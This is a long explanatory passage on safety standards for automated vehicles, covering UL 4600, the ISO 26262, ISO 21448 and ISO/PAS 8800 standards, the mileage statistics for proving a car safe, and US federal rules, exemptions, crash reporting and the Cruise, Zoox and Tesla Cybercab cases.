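UL 4600 has no fixed revision cycle. UL's standards organisation, now called ULSE, lets anyone propose a change at any time through an online system, where members also comment and vote (ULSE, 2025). UL expected to update the standard about once a year. Frequent changes would force makers to keep rewriting their safety cases, so UL 4600 lets them use an older version for a reasonable transition period.

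A second edition appeared in 2022 and a third on 17 March 2023. ANSI lists the third as the most recent, so new editions have come more slowly than UL expected, though UL can also revise the text between editions.

The first edition used light road vehicles as its main example, and Fratrik and Nneji announced plans in 2020 for a separate standard for heavy trucks. ULSE now recommends UL 4600 itself to companies developing driverless trucks. The third edition extends UL 4600 to teams of vehicles such as platoons, which drive close together in a coordinated line. Fratrik and Nneji also listed emergency responders among the road users a safety case should consider. A car that can handle ordinary pedestrians may still fail to respond correctly to a firefighter waving it away from a hose.

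### Who uses it

UL 4600 is voluntary in the United States, whereas the United Nations rules on automated driving require a safety case. ULSE's *Autonomous Vehicles* reports that vehicle makers and robotaxi companies have used the standard to build safety cases, but does not say how many have completed an assessment. Uber's self-driving division helped draft the standard and published its own safety case framework in July 2019, before the standard was finished. Aurora has published the structure of its safety argument, but *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) notes that the public version gives no evidence for its claims. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) called UL 4600 only "a suggested standard".

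Engineers still use UL 4600 as a reference. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (SAE, April 2026) combines it with the newer ISO 5083. UL 4600 has given companies, insurers and researchers a common vocabulary and a shared list of hazards, which they lacked in 2018.

No one knows whether UL 4600 has prevented any crashes. Driverless robotaxis now operate in about ten cities, according to ULSE, but companies do not have to disclose whether they conform to the standard, so outsiders cannot compare crash rates between companies that conform and those that do not. ULSE's website lists 9.1 crashes per million miles for self-driving cars and 4.1 for conventional cars, but gives no source or date. Such figures are also a poor guide to fault. In 33 of the 37 other crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode between September 2016 and March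 2018, another vehicle hit the test car.

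## The ISO standards for road vehicles and the meaning of failure

UL 4600 uses terms intended to be compatible with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which cover narrower parts of vehicle safety. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken circuit or a software bug. ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the road, as in the Tempe crash. In December 2024, ISO added ISO/PAS 8800 for systems that use machine learning, which are assessed by how often a model is wrong and under what conditions.

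### Malfunctions and ISO 26262

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the designers intended. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that this approach assumes a system will be safe if it works exactly as designed.

Engineers start a hazard analysis by asking how each function of a system could go wrong. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, did this for a generic lane-centring system, which steers a car to keep it in its lane. The analysts checked each function against seven prompts, including "loss of function", "more than intended" and "incorrect direction". For the steering command, these would mean that the car stops steering, steers too sharply or steers left instead of right. The analysts then worked out what each malfunction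 would do to the whole car.

Next, the engineers score each hazard on three scales:

| Score | Severity of the harm | Exposure to situations where the fault is dangerous | Controllability by the people involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare | At least 99% could avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Less than 1% of driving time | At least 90% could |
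| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | 1% to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% could |
| 4 | Not used | More than 10% of driving time | Not used |

A lookup table in the standard turns the scores into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D. Adding the scores gives the same answer. A total of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management.

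Suppose a fault in the lane-centring electronics steers a car out of its lane on a motorway. The crash could kill someone, so severity is 3. If the car spends more than a tenth of its time on motorways, exposure is 4. If the steering motor is weak enough for at least 99% of drivers to overpower it, controllability is 1:

3 + 4 + 1 = 8, or ASIL B

In a driverless car, nobody can grab the wheel, so controllability rises to 3:

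3 + 4 + 3 = 10, or ASIL D

The engineers then write a safety goal, such as "a fault shall not steer the car out of its lane", and assign it the hazard's level. At ASIL D, the target for random hardware failures that violate the goal is fewer than one per 100 million hours of operation. The standard also calls for more rigorous software testing at higher levels.

The controllability score, like Boeing's hazard rating for MCAS, depends on an assumption about how people will react. The score is harder to apply when the vehicle has no driver. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) analyses a vehicle that shields roadworks on a motorway's hard shoulder without human supervision. If the vehicle malfunctions, the people who have to react are outside it and may not know anything is wrong.

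NHTSA's study left out perception failures and poor lighting unless an electronic malfunction caused the problem. It therefore did not cover a detector that misses a pedestrian in a dark coat even though its circuits work and its code is correct.

### Good enough for the road: ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. It deals with incomplete specifications, such as one that does not require the car to recognise wheelchairs, and with technology that does not perform well enough, such as a camera that cannot see through heavy rain. A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns either weakness into dangerous behaviour. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road while a driver-assistance system is steering.

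ISO (2022) acknowledges in its introduction that these weaknesses could be called systematic faults, which ISO 26262 already covers, but it treats them separately because they need different remedies. An engineer can fix a bug by making the code match the specification, but that does not help if the specification is wrong or nobody can write one.

The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas. For the automatic braking system, they might look like this:

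| Area | What the maker knows | What the car does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known | Behaves safely | An adult crosses in daylight and the car stops |
| 2 | Known | Behaves dangerously | Low sun blinds the camera and the car brakes late |
| 3 | Unknown | Behaves dangerously | A person behind a large umbrella goes undetected, and nobody has tested this |
| 4 | Unknown | Behaves safely | The detector recognises a person in a carnival costume, though nobody has tested this |

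Development should shrink areas 2 and 3. If a test drive reveals the umbrella problem, the scenario moves from area 3 to area 2. The maker can then retrain the detector, add a radar, lower the car's speed or exclude the condition from the operational design domain. Once tests show that the remaining risk is acceptable, the scenario moves to area 1.

Engineers can do some of the search for area 3 scenarios in simulation. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) presents a program that uses AI to write descriptions of scenes with clutter, narrow passages or hidden objects. A 3D game engine then runs the navigation software in these scenes. If the software violates a safety boundary, the program flags the scene for engineers to examine. This is much faster than waiting for the scene to occur on a road, but it can find only situations that the simulator can represent.

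Nobody can count the unknown hazardous scenarios that remain in area 3, so the maker has to estimate their risk. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), ISO 21448 requires test results to show that this risk meets the maker's acceptance criteria. The maker must also monitor the system after release. ISO added this stage in 2022, when it turned the 2019 specification into a full standard.

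How well testing shrinks area 3 depends on how the risk is spread across hazards. Suppose that ten unknown hazards each occur once in a million miles. Together they occur once in 100,000 miles, and a million miles of testing would have a 63% chance of revealing each one. Fixing the ones found would remove, on average, 63% of the risk. Now suppose that 1,000 unknown hazards each occur once in 100 million miles. The total rate is the same, but a million miles would reveal only about ten, and fixing those would remove about 1% of the risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* calls the second pattern heavy-tailed and warns that ISO 21448 presumes that makers can find enough of the hazards before release.

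Researchers have also questioned how much detail manufacturers should use when describing known hazards. *When and How Severely* (2026) added noise to the sensor data of AI models that plan a car's path. A single noise limit for all driving was stricter than necessary in four of the six scenarios tested, so the paper proposes a separate limit for each scenario. It also proposes a cap on the share of severe errors, because two kinds of noise can have the same average error even though one causes large errors more often. Separate limits would let a car drive in more conditions, but they only work if the car can tell which scenario it is in.

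*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) covers methods that researchers tried only at junctions and others they built for motorways. It also reports gaps in ISO 21448 concerning external interfaces, such as the lights or displays an automated car might use to signal to a pedestrian that it is going to stop.

### How many miles would prove a car safe

The most direct way to estimate the remaining risk is to drive and count the crashes. Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of having none in N miles is then:

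P(no fatal crash) = e^(−λN)

To find the highest rate that is still plausible after N miles without a fatal crash, set this probability to 5%:

e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3 / N

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, such a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. As a benchmark, take 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the rate on US roads in the mid-2010s. To bring the upper bound down to that figure, the car would have to drive:

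N = 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 1,000 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would take five and a half years to drive the required distance. One fatal crash during that time would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. The benchmark counts deaths rather than fatal crashes, and some crashes kill several people, so the comparison slightly favours the automated car.

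Even a car twice as safe as the average human driver would probably fail the test on its first attempt. With half the benchmark rate of fatal crashes, it would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without one.

All this assumes that the car does not change during the test. If the maker updates the software every month and counts only the miles driven by the current version, the fleet of 1,000 cars collects about 4.2 million miles for each version. The upper bound is then 72 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, 66 times the benchmark. The new version may well be safer than the old one, but its crash record alone cannot show that.

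The maker can keep some of the old evidence if it can show where the update changed the car's behaviour. Suppose the new version drives differently on only 1% of miles. To keep the contribution of those miles to the overall rate below the benchmark, the car would have to drive 2.75 million of them without a fatal crash:

0.01 × 3 / 2,750,000 ≈ 1.09 per 100 million miles

Engineers may be able to identify that 1% after a small change to the braking controller, but not after retraining the detector. They can compare both versions on recorded drives, but a recording cannot show how other drivers would have responded if the car had behaved differently.

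Measuring more frequent events, such as the unpredicted crossings that UL 4600's performance indicators can track, gives results much sooner. The count does not establish that fewer of these events would mean fewer deaths, so the maker has to argue that separately.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and errors over a range of inputs

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) acknowledges in its introduction that it cannot set detailed requirements for either the development process or the product, because AI has too many uses and changes too quickly. It instead helps makers build an argument, for each project, that the AI parts of a vehicle are safe.

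ISO/PAS 8800 extends both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 26262 still covers faults in the computer that runs the model, while the ideas in ISO 21448 apply when the computer works correctly but the model is not good enough. Some systems need only two of the three documents. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates how much charge is left in a battery. It does not use ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) applies all three to a driving feature.

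A bug in conventional software either affects a given input or does not, and an engineer can often identify the inputs it affects. A trained model makes some errors almost everywhere, so its safety requirements have to state how often it may be wrong and over what range of inputs. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night. If a tenth of its encounters with pedestrians happen at night, the overall rate is:

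0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

In winter, when perhaps 40% of encounters happen in the dark, the rate becomes:

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%

A model's error rate can change with its inputs even when the model is the same and nothing in the car has broken, so the rate means little unless the maker also defines those inputs. ISO/PAS 8800 calls this the input space definition. If the model meets its requirements in only part of the input space, the AI developers must report this to the engineers responsible for the larger system, who can then restrict where the car drives or add another sensor.

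### The life cycle, followed through a stop sign

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through much of this process for a stop-sign detector. Richard Hawkins, of the University of York, belongs to the British committee that mirrors ISO's work on vehicle electronics.

The process starts outside ISO/PAS 8800, with the vehicle-level analyses under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. For the stop signs, these analyses give a permissible number of misses per 1,000 miles. Engineers then use the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance to set requirements for the model. It must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames where the sign is within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position.

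As with the pedestrian detector, the misses may cluster. A model that detects 19 of 20 signs in every frame and the twentieth in none also reaches 95%, so a requirement for individual frames needs a second one that covers the vehicle's whole approach to each sign.

Another requirement is that, where there is no sign, the model "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This probably means that more than 99% of such frames must be free of false detections. At 20 frames a second, a model at that limit would still report a false sign every five seconds on average, so the software that decides when to brake must wait for several detections. The requirement could also mean only that the model must not make false detections with more than 99% confidence, which would be a much weaker rule.

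The engineers next turn these requirements into a minimum mean average precision of 0.90. This score combines how reliably the model finds signs with how accurately it draws boxes around them. Hawkins warns that the engineers must justify the threshold, because a combined score can hide a trade-off between missed signs and false detections.

Then come the data. Like aviation's draft standard, ISO/PAS 8800 makes the dataset something that engineers specify, check and maintain. Hawkins sets requirements for four properties:

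| Property | Requirement in the example | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images match the car's camera and show British signs | Used German images from a comparable camera and removed signs not found in Britain |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole sign, even if something partly hides it | Trained the people who drew the boxes and checked a random sample |
| Balance | Equal numbers of each sign | Merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and dropped surplus speed-limit signs |
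| Completeness | Every viable combination of listed conditions appears | Used generative AI to add rain and glare, and simple formulas to add fog |

The last requirement is hard to meet. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, or roughly 1,200 for each type. Even if every image of a type showed a different combination, the images would not cover all the combinations, although some may never occur on a road. Synthetic images can fill the gaps, but then the evidence also depends on how realistic they are.

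After training many candidate models and choosing one, the developers test it on data collected by people who did not work on its development. These data deliberately include more extreme conditions than the car would normally meet, so they help reveal weaknesses, but the average score on them does not estimate the error rate on the road. In the example, the model keeps its score of 0.90 until artificial haze reaches the midpoint of the test's scale. The engineers might retrain the model or keep the car off the road in thicker fog.

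The life cycle continues after release. The maker collects data from the road, periodically re-evaluates its safety argument, and repeats validation and approval before installing a retrained model.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for its AI components. It argues that this has not been done for systems that let the driver look away until the car signals them to take over. Hawkins's example has the same gap, because it does not show how missed signs per 1,000 miles were converted into 95% of frames. Without a sound calculation at this stage, a manufacturer could follow every later step correctly and still aim for the wrong error rate.

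### A temporary document and its replacement

ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification (PAS), so ISO has to turn it into an International Standard or withdraw it by December 2030, when its six-year limit ends. ISO 21448 also began as a PAS and became an International Standard three years later.

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, and its record lists two abandoned proposals for a new PAS in two parts. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two projects for full International Standards instead. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define terms and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements for any kind of AI. Later parts can add requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning.

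If the usual 36-month limit runs from registration, the projects must reach the approval stage by October 2029, or by October 2030 with the one extension ISO permits. The later date is only two months before the PAS expires.

The same working group began two technical reports in June 2026. One, listed in DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026), will apply the specification to examples. The other is listed in DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026). Neither can set a pass mark for a detector, because both are technical reports.

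ISO 21448 is under revision too. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026) records that the committee began studying a working draft in July 2026.

### Koopman and Widen's wider definition of safety

San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents caused an injury. A robotaxi that stops in the road because its software cannot determine how to proceed may have no fault and has avoided a crash, but it may be blocking a fire engine.

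Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, and University of Miami law professor William Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that current definitions of safety are too narrow for autonomous vehicles. Human drivers avoid collisions, but they also make way for emergency vehicles, obey the law and decide when conditions are too bad to drive. Without a driver, the car has to do all of this itself.

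Deciding when to stop driving is particularly hard for a learned system. The existing standards address safety within a defined set of conditions, but a car may not detect when it has left them. For example, if its training images contained too few people in yellow clothing, it might not recognise a construction worker directing traffic, and it would have no indication that anything was missing.

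Koopman and Widen also object to judging safety only by total harm. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city, 20 of them pedestrians. If automated cars replaced those drivers and killed 50 people a year, 40 of them pedestrians, total deaths would halve but pedestrian deaths would double. In another example, one maker programmed its cars to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, which led to a recall. Even if a study found that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions, the cars would still be breaking the law.

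The proposed definition would treat safety as meeting a set of constraints. One would usually be that the overall risk is low enough, but others could limit the harm to a particular group or require the car to clear the road for a fire engine. Losses would include damage to property and disruption to public services as well as injuries. Risk would cover patterns of losses, so a series of minor incidents in one poor neighbourhood could count as a serious problem.

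A supporter of total-harm comparisons, which Waymo and Cruise have emphasised in public, could reply that keeping the automated cars in the example off the road would mean 50 more deaths a year. Koopman and Widen accept that constraints may reduce the overall benefit, but they do not think lower total harm is enough if it comes from shifting danger onto other people. More crash data cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides could accept the same figures.

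One could also reply that the existing wording is broad enough, since ISO 26262 already defines unreasonable risk by reference to society's moral concepts, which could include fairness to pedestrians. The authors answer that companies trying to comply cheaply will choose the narrowest reading, and that a standard should be explicit. The text of ISO 26262 supports them, since it limits harm to physical injury or damage to people's health, and hazards to those caused by malfunctions.

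The proposal is weaker on who should choose the constraints. Koopman and Widen count the loss of bus and train passengers to robotaxis as a safety concern, because public transport is much safer than driving. A manufacturer can program a car to pull over for a fire engine, but it cannot keep people on public transport through the car's design, and a city or regulator is better placed to deal with that problem. Koopman and Widen themselves consider it unreasonable to expect designers to assess every such risk before release.

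They also accept that ISO 26262 may keep narrower terms, as long as it does not stop makers from using broader ones. Its next edition appears likely to keep the narrower terms. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), a draft that went out for a 12-week vote on 14 October, still covers hazards from malfunctions and excludes how well a system performs when nothing is broken.

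## United States vehicle rules and the question of who the driver is

The United States has binding safety standards for vehicles, but none yet tests how well an automated driving system drives. UL 4600 and the ISO standards come closer to addressing this, but they are voluntary. The federal standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lamps, mirrors and seat belts, and their wording often assumes a person behind a steering wheel. Since 2015, carmakers and the regulator have argued over how that wording applies to a car with no steering wheel.

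### Federal standards and self-certification

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. By law, each standard must meet a need for safety, be practicable and use objective terms, so most set a fixed test. In the rear visibility test, for example, seven test objects stand behind the car. The image shown to the driver must include the full width and height of five of them and a strip at least 150 millimetres wide of each of the other two.

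The FAA certifies an aircraft before it carries passengers, but no federal official approves a car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets every applicable standard, and may not do so if, using reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading. NHTSA may test the car afterwards. If the car fails, or turns out to have a safety defect that no standard covers, the manufacturer must recall it.

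Traditionally, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states license drivers. Driving software fits both categories because it is vehicle equipment that does a driver's job.

### The 2016 letter to Google

In November 2015, Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving car project, asked NHTSA how the standards applied to a car without a steering wheel or pedals. Google wanted to leave them out because passengers might use them to override the software and cause a crash. NHTSA (2016) replied in a letter dated 4 February.

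Google suggested three ways to read the word "driver". NHTSA could treat the word as meaningless in a driverless car and ignore the provisions that used it. It could treat the software as the driver. Or it could treat whoever sat in the left front seat as the driver, even though that person could not control the car. Google wanted different readings for different provisions. For example, the driver would be the software in the provisions on brakes and the person in the left front seat in those on warning lights.

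Federal rules define the driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system". NHTSA reasoned that no occupant of Google's car could meet this definition, because none of them could drive the car. The agency concluded that it was more reasonable to identify the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever)" was doing the driving, which meant the software. This reading also fits the definition poorly, since software is not an occupant, and NHTSA said it would consider changing the definition.

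The decision gave Google limited help because the agency still had to ask whether the software could meet a requirement written for a human, and how to test that. The table compares some of NHTSA's answers with its later work on the same standards. The planned amendments appear in NHTSA's July 2026 announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

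| Standard | What the wording assumes | NHTSA's answer in 2016 | Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110, tyres | The car has a "driver's side" for the tyre information placard | Google may put it on the left | Proposed April 2026 |
| 101, controls and displays | The driver can reach the controls and see the warning lights | The software may count as the driver, but no test shows what is "visible" to it | Planned |
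| 111, rear visibility | The driver has eyes at a known height | The software may receive the view, but has no eye position to test from | Planned |
| 126, stability control | Testers can measure the angle of the steering wheel | Google cannot certify a car that has no wheel | Planned |
| 135, brakes | A foot control works the brakes | The car does not comply | Proposed June 2026 |
| 108, lamps | The driver's hand or foot switches the headlamp beams | Interpretation cannot remove this requirement | Planned |

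Treating the software as the driver even created a problem with windscreen wipers, because the wiper standard locates part of its test area relative to the driver's seat and software has no seat.

### Where interpretation ends

In its letter, NHTSA explains that an interpretation can clarify a rule but cannot change its substance or contradict its clear language. The agency applied this limit to the turn signals on Google's car. The lighting standard requires turn signals to cancel when the steering wheel turns back. Google's software cancelled them according to the position of the steering rack, the part that turns the wheels, and NHTSA agreed that this matched the purpose of the rule. But the same provision requires a "manually operated control" for cancelling the signals, and Google's car had none.

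The brakes were a similar case, because the standard requires them to be "activated by means of a foot control". Google argued that its software could stop the car as well as the standard required. NHTSA did not dispute this, but replied that passing the braking tests would not "overcome the plain language" of the provision. To change the provision, NHTSA would have to publish a proposal, consider public comments and issue a final rule.

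Like ASME's answers about the boiler code, NHTSA's interpretations cannot change the text they interpret. ASME's committee can approve a revision alongside its answer, but NHTSA took more than ten years after the letter to issue a proposal on brake pedals. NHTSA acknowledged in the letter that rulemaking can be too slow to be the first response to a fast-changing technology.

### Rewriting the standards

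The first major change came in March 2022, when NHTSA amended its standards for protecting occupants in a crash. These had treated the left front seat differently because it was behind a steering wheel. In a car without manual controls, that seat now counts as a passenger seat and must provide the protection required for a front passenger. The rule also exempted delivery vehicles that carry no people from occupant protection standards.

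This rule concerned the car's interior, not how the car drives. NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) had already acknowledged that the agency's regulatory notices focused more on vehicle design than on the performance of driving systems.

NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 standards applied to new vehicle designs. In March 2026, the agency proposed amending its standards to exempt cars without manual controls from the requirements for a gear display, windscreen wipers and defrosters. In June, it proposed to drop the requirement for hand- and foot-operated brake controls in vehicles that no human will ever drive, though these vehicles would still have to meet the braking standard's requirements for stopping.

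NHTSA's amendments, once finished, will make it easier to sell a car without pedals, but they will not make its software better at recognising pedestrians. Most robotaxis and automated heavy trucks on US roads already meet all the federal standards, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). They comply because they keep conventional controls and the standards do not test the system that drives them.

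### Exemptions

Until the wording changes, a manufacturer can ask for an exemption. NHTSA grants special exemptions by letter for purposes such as research and demonstrations. From 2016 to 2025 it issued them for more than 460 imported automated vehicles. American-built vehicles became eligible only in April 2025.

A general exemption lets a company sell or commercially use up to 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA must invite public comment and find that the exemption serves the public interest. The applicant must also meet one of four conditions. One is that complying with the safety standards would prevent it from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as a compliant one.

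These applications have brought safety cases into federal practice. In its guidance, NHTSA asks applicants for a safety case and for descriptions of where the vehicle will operate, how it perceives its surroundings and how it deals with emergency crews. A company that has followed UL 4600 should already have much of this material. A competitor whose robotaxi has a steering wheel and pedals can avoid applying, even if its software is worse.

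The agency has also changed how it supervises exempted vehicles. It used to set one list of conditions for a vehicle's whole life, which did not suit software that might start on a few slow streets and later cover a city. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a permanent condition that requires the vehicles to follow separate operating permissions, which the agency can change as the system improves or problems appear. FDA addresses a similar problem in medical devices through change plans, which let it approve certain changes in advance. NHTSA's method can handle changes that nobody foresaw, but it requires the agency to keep reviewing a system that may change every few weeks.

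### Zoox and Tesla

Zoox, which Amazon owns, built a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals and announced in July 2022 that it had self-certified the vehicle. NHTSA opened an investigation in March 2023 (Korosec, 2025, *Federal regulators give Zoox an exemption for its custom-built robotaxis*). The agency inspected two of the vehicles and, in December 2024, sent Zoox a report listing several apparent violations of the standards.

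The dispute ended without a ruling on how far a company can interpret the standards for itself. Zoox applied for a demonstration exemption in June 2025, NHTSA granted it on 4 August, and the agency closed the investigation. Zoox then sought permission to charge for rides, and in March NHTSA (2026) invited comments on the company's request for exemption from parts of eight standards. On 30 July, the agency approved up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. This was its first commercial exemption for an automated vehicle that carries passengers.

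Tesla has revived the question with its Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla certified that the car met every applicable standard and began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the investigation covers 1,000 cars and says the agency will examine how far the certification relied on Tesla's decision that some standards did not apply.

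Tesla has a commercial reason to avoid the exemption route, which would limit it to 2,500 vehicles a year. Elon Musk's plans depend on building Cybercabs by the millions, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026).

On 10 September, NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) puts the maximum penalty for failing to answer fully and truthfully at $139 million. One request asks Tesla which standards it considers inapplicable to a car without a human driver. If Tesla argues that some standards don't apply for that reason, its argument will be close to the first reading Google suggested in 2015, which NHTSA did not adopt.

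NHTSA's recent proposals lend the argument some support. In its proposal on gear displays, the agency says a display does not serve the same safety need in an automated car without manual controls. In its 2016 letter, it also accepted that some provisions might prove unnecessary in such a car. But the agency would not need to write exceptions if the standards already excluded these cars, and it says that the existing rules remain in force until it finishes changing them. The requirement for a foot control is especially hard to avoid because it does not mention a driver.

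*Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify the car. Tesla had until 30 October to answer. Its public filing is one sentence stating that the entire file is confidential, so other manufacturers cannot learn how Tesla interprets the standards, whereas they could learn how NHTSA interpreted them from its published reply to Google.

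### Crash reports

Because manufacturers certify their own cars, NHTSA depends heavily on learning what goes wrong after sale. Before 2021, it heard about crashes involving automation from news reports, the police or companies that chose to report them. In June 2021, it issued a standing general order requiring companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or driver assistance.

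An amended version of the order took effect in June 2025. It no longer requires companies to report some types of crash that had seldom led to follow-up, or to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report. From then until the end of the year, NHTSA received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. These figures cannot show which technology is safer, because far more cars have driver assistance and NHTSA does not collect the miles driven under the order.

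The reports are more useful for finding individual failures. Between June 2025 and July 2026, NHTSA's discussions with companies about the reports contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. A recall corrects one company's vehicles, but the agency can also learn from a series of similar crashes that it needs a new rule. NHTSA is now drafting a regulation to make the reporting requirements permanent.

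The order can miss dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash, such as a robotaxi blocking a fire engine. In an open letter to developers in July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, described a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. He called the cars' inability to respond properly a "functional insufficiency", a term from ISO 21448 for weaknesses other than malfunctions. He also wrote that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases".

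### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misidentified the crash as a side impact, so the robotaxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

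Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. Under the version of the order then in force, the company had to file a first report within a day and an update after ten days, but neither report mentioned the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, later found that employees had planned to show officials a video of the crash without explaining it. Connection problems interrupted the video at some of these meetings, and the employees did not describe what it showed.

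The reports left out the dragging, so they described a crash that a human driver had started and the robotaxi could hardly have avoided. The dragging was the detail that mattered most to a regulator, because it revealed a fault in how the software behaved after a collision. Once Cruise acknowledged the fault, it recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that the cars would stay still after such a crash.

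California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty and to report more about its operations. In November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deal that deferred prosecution. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

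The order gave the authorities grounds to punish Cruise, but Cruise's reports to NHTSA left out the most important fact. If companies had to submit the video and vehicle data from serious crashes, regulators would depend less on the companies' own descriptions.

### Guidance or binding rules

On 30 July 2026, NHTSA announced new voluntary guidance, which it had last issued in 2017. The subjects it named are what a car does after a crash, dealings with emergency crews, remote assistance, and safety management systems, which are the ways a company finds and controls risks. According to NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*, the agency will release draft chapters as they become ready and accept comments for a year, which it may extend. It will then combine the chapters into a final document.

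Speed is a major argument for guidance. NHTSA issued its 2016 policy on automated vehicles as guidance rather than regulation so that companies would have a framework sooner, while the agency built expertise. Guidance is also easier to correct. The foot brake requirement made sense when NHTSA wrote it, but it has outlasted the assumption behind it because removing it takes another rulemaking. A premature rule about sensors or software might obstruct a safer design in the same way.

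Guidance can also have some legal effect. Sidley points out that it could show what NHTSA considers an unreasonable risk and so influence the agency's decisions about investigations and enforcement. A company that ignored a chapter on emergency crews might find it harder to argue that a problem involving them was unforeseeable.

However, a company can disregard guidance until something goes wrong. Before the Tempe crash, Uber did not have to follow SAE's published advice on supervising test drivers. Guidance can also go out of date even when it is easy to revise, as it did in the nine years between NHTSA's 2017 guidance and the new drafts. NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), from an association of city transport officials, calls for a national framework that meets the needs of cities and emergency crews.

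Developers may want binding rules too, because a federal standard overrides different state standards on the same aspect of a vehicle's performance, and voluntary guidance does not. NHTSA says it wants a single national standard to replace the current patchwork of state rules.

The agency began work on binding performance requirements in March 2026. It expects them to cover "behavioral competencies", with tests that are objective, practicable and repeatable, according to its regulatory agenda, published by the Office of Management and Budget. A three-year, $5 million partnership with an SAE affiliate will gather data for the standards, so the work could continue into 2029.

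The law requires federal standards to be written in objective terms, which makes this task harder. The United States voted in June 2026 for a global regulation that requires safety cases, but a federal standard could not just tell manufacturers to make the risk "acceptably low". NHTSA might instead test whether a car stops when an actor dressed as a firefighter raises a hand. Every laboratory could run that test, but a learned system might pass it and still drive past a real firefighter in a different coat.

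## China's mandatory standard for driver assistance

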